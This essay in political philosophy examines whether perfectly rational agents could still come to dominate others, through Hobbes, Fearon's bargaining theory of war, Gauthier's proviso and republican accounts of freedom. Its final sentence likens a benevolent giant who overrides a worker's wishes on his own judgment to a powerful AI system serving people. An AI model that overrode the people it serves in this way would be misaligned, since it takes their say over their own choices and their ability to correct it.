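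The same reasoning could apply to some people who love power. In section 66, Rawls distinguished three kinds of people who seek excessive power. The unjust man wants it for wealth or security. The bad man enjoys the sense of mastery and wants acclaim. Both have aims that would be acceptable within limits, so a just society might offer them safer ways to pursue those aims. A good surgeon, for example, has both mastery and acclaim without dominating anyone.

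The third, the evil man, wants to rule unjustly *because* his subjects would never agree to it as equals, and he enjoys their humiliation and their knowledge that he caused it. A just society can give him esteem and a satisfying job, but it can't let him rule and humiliate people in this way. Its public commitment to equality might even make unjust rule more attractive to him.

Rawls condemned the evil man for loving injustice but did not claim that he had reasoned badly, and Rawls's account of a person's good makes that claim hard to add. He also described an otherwise intelligent man who enjoys only counting blades of grass, and accepted that if this is really the man's nature, counting grass is good for him. The evil man's plan differs because it wrongs other people. Rawls held that desires that conflict with justice have no claim to be satisfied, however strong. He wrote that if being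 just is not a good for some people, their nature is their misfortune, and he thought that society could rightly restrain them. This supports the "ineffective" half of Berlin's formula but does not prove the "absent" half.

### Whether the taste would survive reflection

A rationalist could draw a reply from Hume, who wrote that if I want a fruit because I think it tastes excellent, I stop wanting it once you convince me that it does not. The philosopher Richard Brandt built a theory of rational desire on a similar idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted a desire as rational only if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. A rationalist can say that the officer's taste for power would fail this test, even though his preferences are consistent.

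Some tastes for power probably would not survive fuller information. The officer may believe that applicants admire him, and lose his pleasure when he hears them imitating him in the corridor. Or he may learn that he began to enjoy their fear only after his own supervisor humiliated him, and find that the enjoyment fades. But Gidseg's subjects knew that the points were worthless, and many bought control over them anyway, so they had no obvious false belief to correct. The evil man is a harder case still. He enjoys vividly understanding what the people he dominates suffer, so more information could strengthen his desire.

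The rationalist could answer that someone who still wants power for its own sake has not yet reflected enough. But without an independent standard for how much reflection is enough, no desire for power that remains after reflection could count against this answer.

An experiment could avoid this by fixing in advance what counts as reflection. Researchers could have people play a game like Gidseg's, then show half of them what they had spent, what they had gained, and the best arguments against wanting such control. The other half would read something unrelated. A week later, everyone would play again in private, at the same prices and for higher stakes. If spending on power fell sharply among those who had reflected, and fell further with each round of reflection, this would be evidence that the taste for power depends on not thinking about it. If spending levelled off well above zero among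 people who could accurately explain the arguments, this would be evidence against the rationalist's view.

Even if spending fell, participants who read how it felt to be on the receiving end might have given up power out of sympathy rather than reason. Hume warned that people often mistake calm passions, such as benevolence, for reason, because both operate without much feeling. To test for this, a third group could read the same facts and arguments without the personal accounts. If only the accounts reduced spending, reflection would have worked by arousing kindness the participants already had, and it would not work on the evil man, who has none.

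## Why agents with no wish to dominate may still strike first

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) thought that people without a government would have a reason to master one another even if reflection had cured them all of the taste for power. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that even a man who could "be content with a moderate power" may seek more because he cannot otherwise secure what he already has.

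In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence and glory. People compete when two of them want something they cannot both enjoy, and since they are roughly equal in ability, each can hope to win. Diffidence, or distrust, arises because each person knows that others may attack him. Hobbes thought the most reasonable protection was to strike first and "by force, or wiles, to master the persons of all men he can", until nobody is left who could endanger him. Glory leads people to hurt those who show contempt for them.

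Hobbes added that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but he thought they could not survive for long by only defending themselves, so they too must increase their power over others. Commentators now call the first group dominators, who prefer to attack whatever others do. They call the second group moderates, who prefer peace if others keep it and seek power over other people only as a means to safety.

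Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, points out that Hobbes had already argued that striking first is reasonable when he introduced people who want to dominate, with the word "Also". On this reading, such people make the conflict worse but do not start it. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, agree, and add that glory affects moderates as well. Because a reputation for weakness attracts attackers and a reputation for power attracts allies, even a person who cares nothing for honour may have a reason to avenge an insult.

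### Anna and Ruth

Suppose government has collapsed in Anna's valley. Tonight she and her neighbour Ruth can each either stay at home or raid the other's farm, take her weapons and make her work under orders. The table shows how much Anna, a moderate, values each outcome.

| | Ruth waits | Ruth attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna waits** | 4 | −96 |
| **Anna attacks** | 3 | 1 |

Anna likes peace best. Raiding her neighbour Ruth while she sleeps would make Anna safe but leave her with a prisoner she does not want. If both set out armed, they fight and both fare badly. If only Ruth attacks, Anna may lose her freedom or her life.

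Let *q* be the probability that Ruth waits. For Anna, waiting is then worth 4*q* − 96(1 − *q*), and attacking is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*). Waiting is at least as good as attacking only if *q* is 97/98 or more, so it is reasonable for Anna to wait only if she is about 99 per cent sure that Ruth will too.

Now suppose that two people in every hundred are dominators, that Anna cannot tell who they are, and that every other moderate waits. Waiting is worth 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 96 = 2.00 to Anna, and attacking is worth 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 1 = 2.96, so she should attack. Every other moderate can do the same calculation, so they all attack, even though they prefer peace and none of them has reasoned badly. Two moderates who meet then get 1 each instead of the 4 they would get if both waited.

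If only one agent in a hundred is a dominator, waiting is worth 3.00 and attacking 2.98, so the moderates can keep the peace among themselves. But the difference is so small that if Anna thinks more than about one moderate in 5,000 will attack out of fear, she should attack too.

If there are no dominators at all, peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, meaning that in either case neither Anna nor Ruth could do better by changing her choice alone. Each does better to wait if she expects the other to wait, and to attack if she expects the other to attack. So even if it is common knowledge that both are rational, neither can infer from this which equilibrium to expect.

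This contradicts the claim in Berlin's reconstruction that wholly rational beings cannot come into conflict, at least if "rational" means instrumentally rational, but it does not show that they must come into conflict. The case with two dominators in a hundred is a stronger objection to the assumption, because there Anna has *sufficient* reason to make Ruth her prisoner. The modest version of the reason thesis is therefore false of Anna, even though she has no intrinsic desire for power.

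The result depends heavily on how bad it is to wait while the other person attacks. If Anna had a stone house and a good lock, this outcome might be worth −6 to her instead of −96. She would then need to be only 87.5 per cent sure that Ruth would not attack, and moderates could still be at peace with one another in a valley where 12 people in a hundred were dominators.

Eggers thinks moderates would attack even if they met only other moderates. He assumes they follow a maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Attacking can never leave Anna with less than 1, so under this rule she attacks. But the rule ignores probabilities, and someone who always followed it when her life was at stake would hardly dare to cross a road. Eggers defends it for Hobbes's state of nature because nobody there can be sure what to expect from others. He therefore assumes the fear in the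 valley, which still needs to be explained.

### How many dominators a war needs

Political theorists have modeled this fear in several ways, and they disagree about whether it depends on dominators. According to Eggers, Graham Dodds and David Shoemaker argued that the game played in Hobbes's state of nature depends on who meets whom. Two dominators are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Two moderates are in an assurance game like Anna and Ruth's. A moderate and a dominator are in what Dodds and Shoemaker called an assurance dilemma, in which the dominator will certainly attack, so the moderate should too.

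Eggers accepts all three games but thinks something else must first make the moderates afraid, namely competition for goods that two people both need to survive and cannot share. Such competition is a zero-sum game, in which one person's gain is the other's loss, and he holds that it has no cooperative outcome. Shortages in only some places or seasons would be enough to make people wary everywhere. This explains the fear without supposing that anyone enjoys conquest. But the claim that cooperation is impossible is too strong if a fight might injure both sides. Clara and Hugo, who had one dose of medicine between them, could draw lots, which would give each the same chance of the dose as an even fight, without the risk of injury.

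Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, treats uncertainty about other people's motives as the main cause of conflict. In his model, people are either moderates or dominators, and nobody knows which type the other person is. According to Schaefer and Sohn's summary, universal attack is the only equilibrium if dominators are numerous enough or if people value their own lives highly enough. The same happens in Anna's valley. The worse it is to let someone else strike first, the fewer dominators it takes to make the moderates strike. If the payoff for letting someone else strike first were −996 instead of −96, two dominators in a thousand people would be enough.

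Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes did not think people valued life above everything, since he wrote that life's pains can lead them to count death among the goods. The point about Hobbes is fair, but it matters less for the no-domination assumption. If a society's members value their lives as highly as most people do, Chung's argument works with only a few dominators.

In Peter Vanderschraaf's 2006 computer simulation, which Schaefer and Sohn also describe, players with varied preferences meet repeatedly and adjust their behaviour according to what has worked best. If the population contains any dominators, it drifts towards war. Without them it generally stays at peace, unless moderates often attack by accident. Vanderschraaf did not assume that his players were fully rational, or that they had common knowledge of each other's rationality. His result is therefore a better guide to how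 distrust spreads among ordinary people than to what Berlin's perfectly rational beings would do.

Schaefer and Sohn's own "Trust-unravelling Model" does assume common knowledge of rationality, which in this case makes things worse. Strangers play in pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $3 and the other gets nothing. A person's "modesty" is the satisfaction he loses for each dollar of difference between his payment and the other person's. Someone with a modesty of 0.5 values defecting against a cooperator at 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so he would rather cooperate and get 2. Someone with a modesty of 0.2 values it at 2.4, so he defects. Anyone with a modesty below one-third will defect whatever the other person does.

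In one of their examples, modesty varies evenly across the population from 0.2 to 1, and nobody can see anyone else's. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. One-sixth of the population has a modesty below one-third and will certainly defect, so at most 83 per cent will cooperate.
2. At that rate, cooperating is too risky for anyone with a modesty below 0.5. At most 62.5 per cent will cooperate.
3. Even the most modest people need the rate to be at least 67 per cent before they will take the risk, so nobody cooperates.

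Everyone can work this out in advance, so cooperation fails before anyone defects. If people could see one another's modesty, about 69 per cent of pairs could cooperate.

Nobody in this example enjoys being ahead of other people. Schaefer and Sohn reserve "dominator" for those who do, and they note the objection that their unconditional defectors would count as dominators on the usual definition. Their distinction is useful for the no-domination assumption because the people who set off the collapse want money and are not bothered enough by inequality to forgo it. The desire thesis could therefore be true of the whole population without preventing the collapse.

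But the collapse requires a population that is not too altruistic, as Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge. They prove that it occurs with any share of unconditional defectors, however small, when modesty varies evenly up to a maximum of 1. If modesty varied evenly from 0.3 to 3 instead, the same formula shows that the reasoning could stop with about 98 per cent of people still cooperating.

### Why rational enemies may fail to make a deal

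In these games people can only attack or refrain, but real enemies can also bargain. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that this makes war between rational states much harder to explain than most scholars had thought. His theory is about states, but writers on AI have since applied it to artificial agents.

In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Since war always destroys something, there should be a peaceful deal that leaves both sides better off. Hobbes showed why people might want to attack, but a rationalist can fairly ask why they do not make such a deal instead. Fearon considered three possible answers.

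**Private information.** If each state is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon followed the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate, so the states can disagree like this only if one knows something that the other does not. They cannot resolve the disagreement simply by telling each other what they know, because each has an incentive to lie.

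Suppose North may have secretly strengthened its army. War would be worth $60 to a strong North, which would win 80 per cent of the time, but only $30 to a weak one. South thinks there is a one-in-four chance that North is strong. North says it is, but a weak North would say the same to get a better offer. South can offer $60 and keep $40 for certain, or it can offer $30, which only a weak North will accept. With the low offer, South keeps $70 three times out of four and gets nothing from the war in the remaining case, an average of $52.50. South therefore rationally makes the low offer and accepts a one-in-four risk of war.

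Neither state can tell beforehand how this will turn out. *War Is in the Error Term* turns this uncertainty into a general objection to Fearon, arguing that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

A **commitment problem** arises when both sides prefer a bargain to fighting, but one of them will later gain by breaking the bargain. Fearon's main case is a shift in power. Suppose a piece of land yields $100 a year forever, and each state values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, so the land is worth $1,000 in total. A war costs each side $100, and the winner keeps the land. South has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20 per cent chance from next year on.

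If South fights now, it expects 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = $400. The most North can give it this year is the whole $100. Next year, North will need to offer only what South could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = $100, or $90 at this year's value. Peace is therefore worth at most $190 to South, so it attacks. Under Fearon's condition, the declining side fights if it expects more from war now than from the largest possible concession now plus whatever it could still extract by threats later.

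Both states would prefer to share the income equally for ever, which would be worth $500 to each. North would promise this today, but next year it would gain by breaking the promise. Fearon therefore blamed preventive war on the inability to make binding promises rather than on the shift in power itself. A small shift is harmless even without binding promises. If South's chance were to fall only to 45 per cent, peace could be worth up to $415 to it, more than it would get by fighting.

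Anna and Ruth have a similar problem, because each gains an advantage by striking first. If the state that attacked first in Fearon's original example won 80 per cent of the time, a surprise attack would be worth $60 to either state. No division of $100 gives both states $60, so at least one would be tempted to attack whatever they agreed.

**Indivisible goods.** Two princes cannot both sit on the Spanish throne. Fearon accepted that a dispute over something indivisible could in principle lead rational states to war, but he doubted that this explains many wars. States can usually compensate the loser with money or something else, and they can take turns or draw lots. He reported that Mafia families had apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Custom and domestic politics, rather than the nature of a throne, would have made alternating kings unworkable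 in Spain.

Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible goods are a form of commitment problem, not a separate explanation. A lottery like Clara and Hugo's works only if the loser accepts the result.

### What would make it safe to wait

Full rationality removes some causes of war. Rational people do not overlook its costs, they can find any split that both sides prefer to fighting, and they draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. But Anna cannot work out what Ruth wants just from knowing that Ruth is instrumentally rational, since a perfectly consistent person can have a taste for power, as the licensing officer does.

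If substantive rationality includes having peaceful ends, and it is common knowledge that everyone is substantively rational, then Anna has no dominators to fear and Schaefer and Sohn's chain of reasoning cannot start. Chung (2022) reached a related conclusion about John Locke's state of nature, arguing that war requires some failure of knowledge, such as uncertainty about whether others are morally motivated. He suggested that this would justify only a very limited government to correct such failures. But people do not learn each other's motives just by being rational, so everyone in the valley could be peaceful without anyone knowing it.

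Even if Anna and Ruth both know that the other prefers peace, they still have to settle which equilibrium to expect. Talking may not settle this, because Ruth would promise to wait even if she planned to attack. Attacking is worth 3 to her if Anna waits and only 1 if Anna attacks. In practice, talking often works. Schaefer and Sohn cite laboratory experiments on games of this kind, in which communication made the better outcome overwhelmingly likely. But the players in a laboratory are not risking their lives, and even one or two per cent of doubt matters to Anna's safety.

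A rationalist's best reply is that fully rational people keep their promises. Kant and Spinoza both thought that reason forbids deceit. If they were right, and everyone knew that others would act accordingly, Ruth's promise to wait would be enough. North could truthfully report the strength of its army and bind itself to share the land equally, and Clara and Hugo could draw lots. This would solve nearly all the problems Hobbes and Fearon describe, without police. But the rationalist must show that reason requires people to keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, which the Foole denied. People must also be able to tell an honest person from someone who is convincingly pretending to be honest.

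Without such knowledge, people have to rely on signals that a dishonest person would not send. Suppose that a dominator gets 4 for attacking someone who waits, 3 for mutual peace and 1 for mutual attack. If Ruth publicly burns the ladder and ropes she would need for a raid, she loses little as a moderate but gives up her best outcome as a dominator. Anna can therefore learn something about which type Ruth is, as long as Ruth cannot hide a second ladder. Rationality lets Anna interpret the signal, but the available technology determines whether a suitable signal exists. For example, if the same equipment served equally well for attack and defence, burning it would leave Ruth unable to defend herself.

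Repeated dealings can restrain even a dominator. Suppose Ruth gets 3 from each meeting with Anna if she keeps the peace. If she attacks once, she gets 4 now but only 1 at every later meeting, because Anna will never trust her again. If the chance of another meeting is always at least one in three, Ruth does no worse by keeping the peace. Hobbes's answer to the Foole was partly that nobody who needs allies can risk becoming known for breaking agreements. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* takes the passage to show that Hobbes saw ample room for cooperation without a sovereign.

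This remedy is least effective where Hobbes's argument is strongest, because a dead or disarmed victim cannot retaliate, and if a first strike can be decisive there may be no later meeting. Cooperation also fails when each encounter is a prisoner's dilemma and both people know which one will be the last. They have no reason to cooperate at the last meeting, so they have none at the one before it, and if their rationality is common knowledge, the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. If there is no known end, cooperation can be an equilibrium among patient people, but as Schaefer and Sohn note, so can many other patterns, including constant fighting. Rational people then still need some way to settle on cooperation, such as a custom or a public agreement.

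Verifiable commitments would help where repetition does not. Inspectors could check the size of North's army, although North might refuse because an inspection would also show South how to beat it. A neutral party could hold the income from the land and pay out equal shares, so that North would have no opportunity to break its promise. In the valley, a court that reliably took 2 from anyone who attacked a peaceful neighbour would reduce a dominator's gain from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 she gets from peace. She would still want to dominate, but she would not attack as long as she expected her neighbours to keep the peace too. Fully rational people might design such arrangements well, but they would still need people or machines to run them, and enough trust to disarm while setting them up.

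Hobbes thought that only a sovereign with nearly unlimited authority could provide this security. Such a ruler would protect Anna from Ruth, but he could also take her farm whenever he liked, so she would be trading the danger of domination by Ruth for domination by him. A court with narrower powers would be better for her, as long as somebody could stop it from exceeding them.

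## Domination that comes from unequal power

Anna and Ruth were evenly matched. Each could ruin the other, so both had something to gain from a truce or a court. A party too strong to fear the other doesn't need to strike first, but it also has little reason to agree to either.

### Creatures too weak to resist

In section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined that we lived among creatures who were rational but so much weaker than us, in body and mind, that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They would have no property rights against us and would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

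Hume argued that justice exists because it is useful. People accept rules of property because each gains from the restraint of the others. Where goods are so plentiful that nobody needs to take from anyone, the rules have no use, and in his view they would never arise. They are also useless to a party so powerful that others cannot harm it, since it gains nothing from their restraint. Hume thought such unequal parties would not form a society, because one would command and the other would obey.

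Even if the stronger party in this story doesn't want power, is as humane as Hume hoped, and never takes anything, it still dominates the weaker creatures because only its kindness protects them. Kant and Gewirth would reply that these creatures, however weak, have rights because they are rational agents. But Kant and Gewirth would have to prove this to the stronger party, and Conrad has shown how hard that is.

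Hume thought that humans stand in this relation to animals. He also mentioned two human cases, which fit less well. He wrote that Europeans were so much stronger than American Indians that they were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position, and threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He also wrote that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, but that women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance. The condition is therefore hard to meet among humans. Colonised peoples often fought back, and, as Hobbes pointed out, even the weakest person can kill the strongest with help or by surprise. But people can get very poor terms without being completely helpless.

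### A contract between unequals

In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the American economist James Buchanan (1919–2013) imagined two people on an island without law. Each can grow food, guard his own store or raid the other's. If neither raids, each can gain by starting to. They end up in an equilibrium in which each divides his effort between producing, guarding and stealing. Buchanan called what each then has the "natural distribution", a term he took from the economist Winston Bush.

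Two people who guard their goods and steal from each other would each be better off if they did less of both, so Buchanan thought that their first agreement would be a kind of disarmament. They can agree to this without being equals or thinking that the other is entitled to what he has. If one is much stronger, he may prefer to let the other work and then seize nearly everything. Their agreement may then resemble a contract of slavery, in which the weaker person produces goods for the stronger one and in return is allowed to keep a little more than he needs to survive. Both gain because neither has to put as much effort into fighting.

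Buchanan was not recommending slavery, and he admitted that this was a "somewhat tortuous" way to interpret it. He wanted to explain how law could arise among self-interested people without assuming that they start out equal. He also noticed that a strong person may do better in anarchy than under a rule that everyone keeps what they produce, and so would never agree to that rule.

Suppose Conrad and Tom could together produce stone worth 100 if Tom worked willingly and Conrad needed no guards. Without an agreement, Conrad will force Tom to work and have 60 left after paying the guards. Tom will have 0, which means he barely survives. These are their fallbacks, and an agreement would add 40 to the total. If they split this gain equally, Conrad gets 60 + 20 = 80 and Tom gets 0 + 20 = 20.

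The procedure does not favour Conrad. Both men consent and gain the same amount, so the inequality comes entirely from the fallbacks. If Conrad could gain nothing by coercion, each man would make 30 working his own rock face alone. Cooperation would again add 40, and an equal split would give each man 50.

Conrad could get more than 80 by making threats. Suppose he threatens to stop the work for a while and burn down Tom's hut if the talks fail, which would leave Conrad with 50 and Tom with −30. An agreement is now worth 80 more than no agreement, and splitting that gain equally gives Conrad 90 and Tom 10. Conrad doesn't have to carry out the threat if Tom believes it.

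| What Conrad can do if talks fail | Fallbacks (Conrad, Tom) | Gain from agreement | Result (Conrad, Tom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force Tom to work and burn his hut | 50, −30 | 80 | 90, 10 |
| Force Tom to work | 60, 0 | 40 | 80, 20 |
| Work alone | 30, 30 | 40 | 50, 50 |

### Gauthier's proviso

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, argued that rational bargaining has to start from what people would have if everyone obeyed a condition he called the proviso, that nobody may better himself by making someone else worse off. He rejected Buchanan's view that it starts from what people would get without cooperating, and the economist John Harsanyi's view that it starts from what they would get if they carried out their threats. Gauthier adapted the proviso from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that a person who takes land for himself must leave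 "enough, and as good" for others.

The proviso's baseline is how Tom would have fared if Conrad had not been there. Alone, Tom would have made 30. Conrad's coercion leaves Tom with 0 and gives Conrad 30 more than he could make by himself, so the proviso forbids it. But the proviso does not make people equal. If Tom were a poor quarryman who could make only 5 by himself, the permitted fallbacks would be 30 for Conrad and 5 for Tom, and an equal split of the gain would give Conrad 62.50 and Tom 37.50.

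Gauthier had to show that a rational Conrad would accept this limit. Margaret Moore writes in *Gauthier Contractarian Morality* that Gauthier wanted to derive morality "from the non-moral premises of rational choice", so he could not simply say that coercion is unfair.

His argument concerns what happens after people have made a bargain, and he illustrated it with a tale about masters and slaves. Slavery is bad for both sides, since the masters have to pay for force and the slaves suffer it. Someone therefore suggests that the masters give up the chains and whips, and that the slaves keep serving voluntarily in return for better treatment, which seems to benefit everyone. But once the masters have disarmed, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving, because they had found the bargain attractive only when the alternative was the whip.

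Gauthier concluded that rational people keep only bargains that are roughly fair, meaning those that start from fallbacks the proviso allows. He called this narrow compliance. If a person is known to keep any bargain that is better than no bargain, others have an incentive to ruin his fallback before negotiating. If everyone knows that he keeps only fair bargains, nobody can gain by enslaving him first and negotiating afterwards.

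Conrad, however, does not have to negotiate. If he knows that Tom will keep only fair bargains, he can free Tom and get 50, or keep forcing him to work and get 60, so he will keep forcing him. Because of his principles, Tom then loses the 20 he could have had under the unfair agreement.

Narrow compliance protects Tom only if coercion brings Conrad less than the 50 he would get from a fair bargain. Suppose Tom and the other labourers work slowly, break their tools and run away, so that Conrad has to hire more guards and has only 45 left. The fair bargain is then better for him. Whether a rational master accepts the proviso therefore depends on how much trouble his slaves can make for him. This is close to what Hume said about creatures whose resentment we never feel.

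The tale of the masters and slaves has the same limitation. The former slaves can stop serving only because the masters cannot easily enslave them again. If Conrad could easily recall his guards within an hour, Tom would have a good reason to keep the agreement that gives Conrad 80. Both might call Tom's work voluntary, and years might pass without either mentioning the guards.

Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem in Gauthier's definition of narrow compliance, and Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, proposed an amendment to solve it. But a better definition would not change the choice between 50 and 60. Percy Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, pointed out that people in Gauthier's theory already have rights when they start to bargain. The agreement rests on those rights, so it cannot justify them. Gauthier wrote that fair procedures lead to an impartial outcome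 "only from an impartial initial position".

For people of roughly equal strength who expect to cooperate for a long time, the proviso may well follow from rationality. They gain little from coercion because others can resist, and they lose a lot if nobody will work with them. Between people as unequal as Conrad and Tom, the proviso is an additional moral requirement. Gauthier accepted a similar limit, writing that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. Conrad therefore has *sufficient* instrumental reason to dominate Tom, even if he neither enjoys it nor fears Tom.

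### The kindly master

Gauthier's proviso forbids people from profiting by making others worse off. It does not apply to Anna's daughter, who has never closed the sluice and gains nothing from her right to do so. Philip Pettit's theory covers cases like hers.

In Pettit's view, a person makes a choice freely only if nobody else has an uncontrolled power to interfere in it. His main example is a slave who does as he likes, but only because a kindly master lets him. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, takes this idea from Roman thought, where the law protected a free person in a standard range of choices, whatever anyone else wanted him to do.

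Power does not count as domination when the person it affects controls it. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Thomas Simpson (2017) describes a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet. He makes her promise not to return it until a day after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on terms he set. She would dominate him if she kept the key out of spite, or because she had decided that he should give up drinking altogether.

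Her good intentions would not help. Pettit wrote that freedom requires independence even from "the goodwill of others". In his view, a powerful person who sincerely believes that interference is wrong might still interfere out of weakness of will or malice, so something outside that person has to check their power. If Pettit is right, a master fully persuaded by Kant still dominates his slaves until he frees them and the law prevents him from taking them back.

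### The gentle giant

The philosopher Matthew Kramer denied that having power over others is enough to make them less free. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), he imagined a giant who could easily subjugate all his neighbours but lives alone, gathering food and meditating. The giant has no wish to rule anyone and never will. As Simpson explains, Kramer accepted that the giant dominates his neighbours, but not that this reduces their freedom.

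*Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that for Kramer and Ian Carter, another defender of freedom as non-interference, how free a person is now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with him later. This view explains why slaves are less free even under most kindly masters. A slave can insult his master or spend the evening with friends, but he probably cannot do both, because even a kind master may lose his temper. He is less free because he cannot combine these actions. The giant's neighbours lose no such combinations, since he will leave them alone whatever they do.

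Goldwater, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, traces the disagreement to how slavery and unfreedom are connected. Carter and Kramer treat the connection as a matter of fact and likelihood, while Pettit treats it as conceptual. On Pettit's view, being free means having a certain status, which a slave lacks however his master behaves.

Pettit's best argument builds on Berlin's claim that people cannot make themselves free by giving up the desires that others prevent them from satisfying. A prisoner, for example, does not become free by learning to love his cell. In a 2011 article on Berlin, Pettit argued that people cannot make themselves free by flattering the powerful either. If freedom depended only on the probability of interference, a slave could become freer by grovelling so well that his master was never angry with him.

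This persuasively shows that something is wrong with the slave's position, but it is less clear that the wrong is a loss of freedom. Carter and Kramer can say that the grovelling slave has lowered his risk by giving up many other things he might have done, including speaking his mind, so his overall freedom may have shrunk.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that republicans ignore probability. They separate the chance that a powerful person will want to interfere from the chance that he will succeed if he tries. Suppose a kindly master has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to stop Tom from going to market, and would certainly succeed. A hostile neighbour has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to stop him, but the courts would block the neighbour 95 times out of 100. Each poses a 1 per cent risk that Tom will miss the market. For Lovett and Pettit, only the chance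 of success if the person tries matters to whether Tom has enough protection, so he is far freer in relation to the neighbour. Their rough test is whether he can look the other person in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

### A society of saints

Simpson argued that no one can meet Pettit's standard. Suppose three benevolent masters live near a slave, and no single master could overpower him but any two could. The slave still does as he likes only because no two of them decide to stop him. Simpson compared him to a strong young Dalit, a member of the group that the Indian caste system treats as untouchable, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. If everyone in the village has sincerely rejected caste, nobody will attack him. But if good convictions never count as protection, the villagers still dominate him, because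 any small group of them could join forces against him.

The same is true of everyone who lives among other people. A state can protect individuals from such groups, but then the people must be strong enough to resist the state. A people that strong could also crush any individual. Simpson concluded that on Pettit's definition, domination would survive in Kant's kingdom of ends, where everyone is a saint. He took this as a reason to reject the definition. In his view, a person can be free even when only civic virtue restrains other people.

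A rationalist should welcome Simpson's conclusion, because if people's characters can make others free, perfectly rational people with peaceful ends might be free among themselves. On Pettit's definition, the outcome thesis is false even for saints. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts that it is false for a kingdom of ends without a state.

Lovett and Pettit agreed with Simpson that self-restraint, however virtuous, does not remove domination. But they denied that a group has the power to interfere just because its members could combine. Suppose two people who live beside a park would each like to attack a woman who jogs there, but neither could do it alone. They have no power over her until each knows that the other wants to attack and they have some obvious way to coordinate. Finding out is risky, because most neighbours would be horrified by the suggestion. By contrast, white customers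 in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century knew that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the others would back him up, so they dominated that customer even if none of them said anything.

The distinction explains why most of us are not dominated by every pair of strangers we pass. But the jogger is safe because her neighbours cannot read one another's minds. Fully rational people who could reliably recognise one another's intentions would escape much of the distrust that Hobbes described, but they would also find it easier to combine against one of them if they wanted to. On Lovett and Pettit's test, such a society might contain more groups with the power to dominate than ours does.

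Niko Kolodny, an American political philosopher, thinks that republicans have noticed a real wrong but misdescribed it. He thinks a slave's complaint against a kindly master is that the slave is the master's inferior. A slave who was certain that his master would never interfere would still have this complaint. Kolodny also argues that Pettit's remedy leaves citizens under the power of the state, because an equal but tiny share in choosing a government does not give any individual control over it.

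Kolodny's view is more favourable to the rationalists in one respect. According to Lovett and Pettit, he thinks that the powerful can avoid subordinating others if they are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using their power. Lovett and Pettit reply that domination remains even then. In his 2026 paper, Pettit adds that republicans have always cared mainly about the free person, not about each free choice separately. That brings him closer to Kolodny, since both theories then centre on a person's standing among others.

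### Whether reason can take a power away

Kramer's giant will never interfere with anyone. Now suppose that he is also perfectly rational, and that it is impossible for him to enslave his neighbours because reason forbids it. Does he still have the power to enslave them?

In one sense he does. Simpson discusses a test that Kolodny suggested on the republicans' behalf. The test is whether the giant would succeed if he willed to interfere and everyone else's will stayed the same. He would, because being rational has not made him any weaker. But this giant cannot will to interfere, so the test shows what a different giant with the same strength could do.

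Pettit's theory is more compatible with the rationalist's view than it first appears. Simpson reports in a note that Pettit allows one kind of internal check to remove domination, the kind that disables a person as a phobia does. A master with a paralysing terror of whips lacks the power to whip anyone. Reason is not much like a phobia, since the giant can calmly consider enslaving his neighbours and understands how he would do it. But Pettit distrusted moral conviction because someone who holds it may still act from weakness of will or malice, and rationalists conceive of a perfectly rational being as having neither. Lovett and Pettit require protection that holds however the powerful person's preferences might vary. If the giant's preferences cannot vary, his neighbours already have this protection and have no reason to flatter him.

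The rationalist can therefore reasonably claim that this giant does not dominate anyone. But the claim covers only beings who *cannot* be irrational, not those who just happen to be rational. Kant distinguished a holy will, which necessarily agrees with the moral law, from the human will, which can always depart from it. Suppose Anna's daughter reasons perfectly today but might not after a fever or a bereavement. Then she can close the sluice, in the ordinary sense of "can", and her neighbours' harvest depends on her staying well. A society of people like her would contain domination wherever one person had uncontrolled power over another, even if they all reasoned perfectly all their lives.

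The infallible giant would never interfere without sufficient reason, but reason may sometimes require him to interfere. Suppose he judges that the quarry face is unsafe and carries Tom home, although Tom knows the risk and wants to finish the job. The giant could not have acted out of malice or by mistake, but he acted on his own judgment, and Tom had no say. The same problem would arise with a benevolent AI system far stronger than the people it served.

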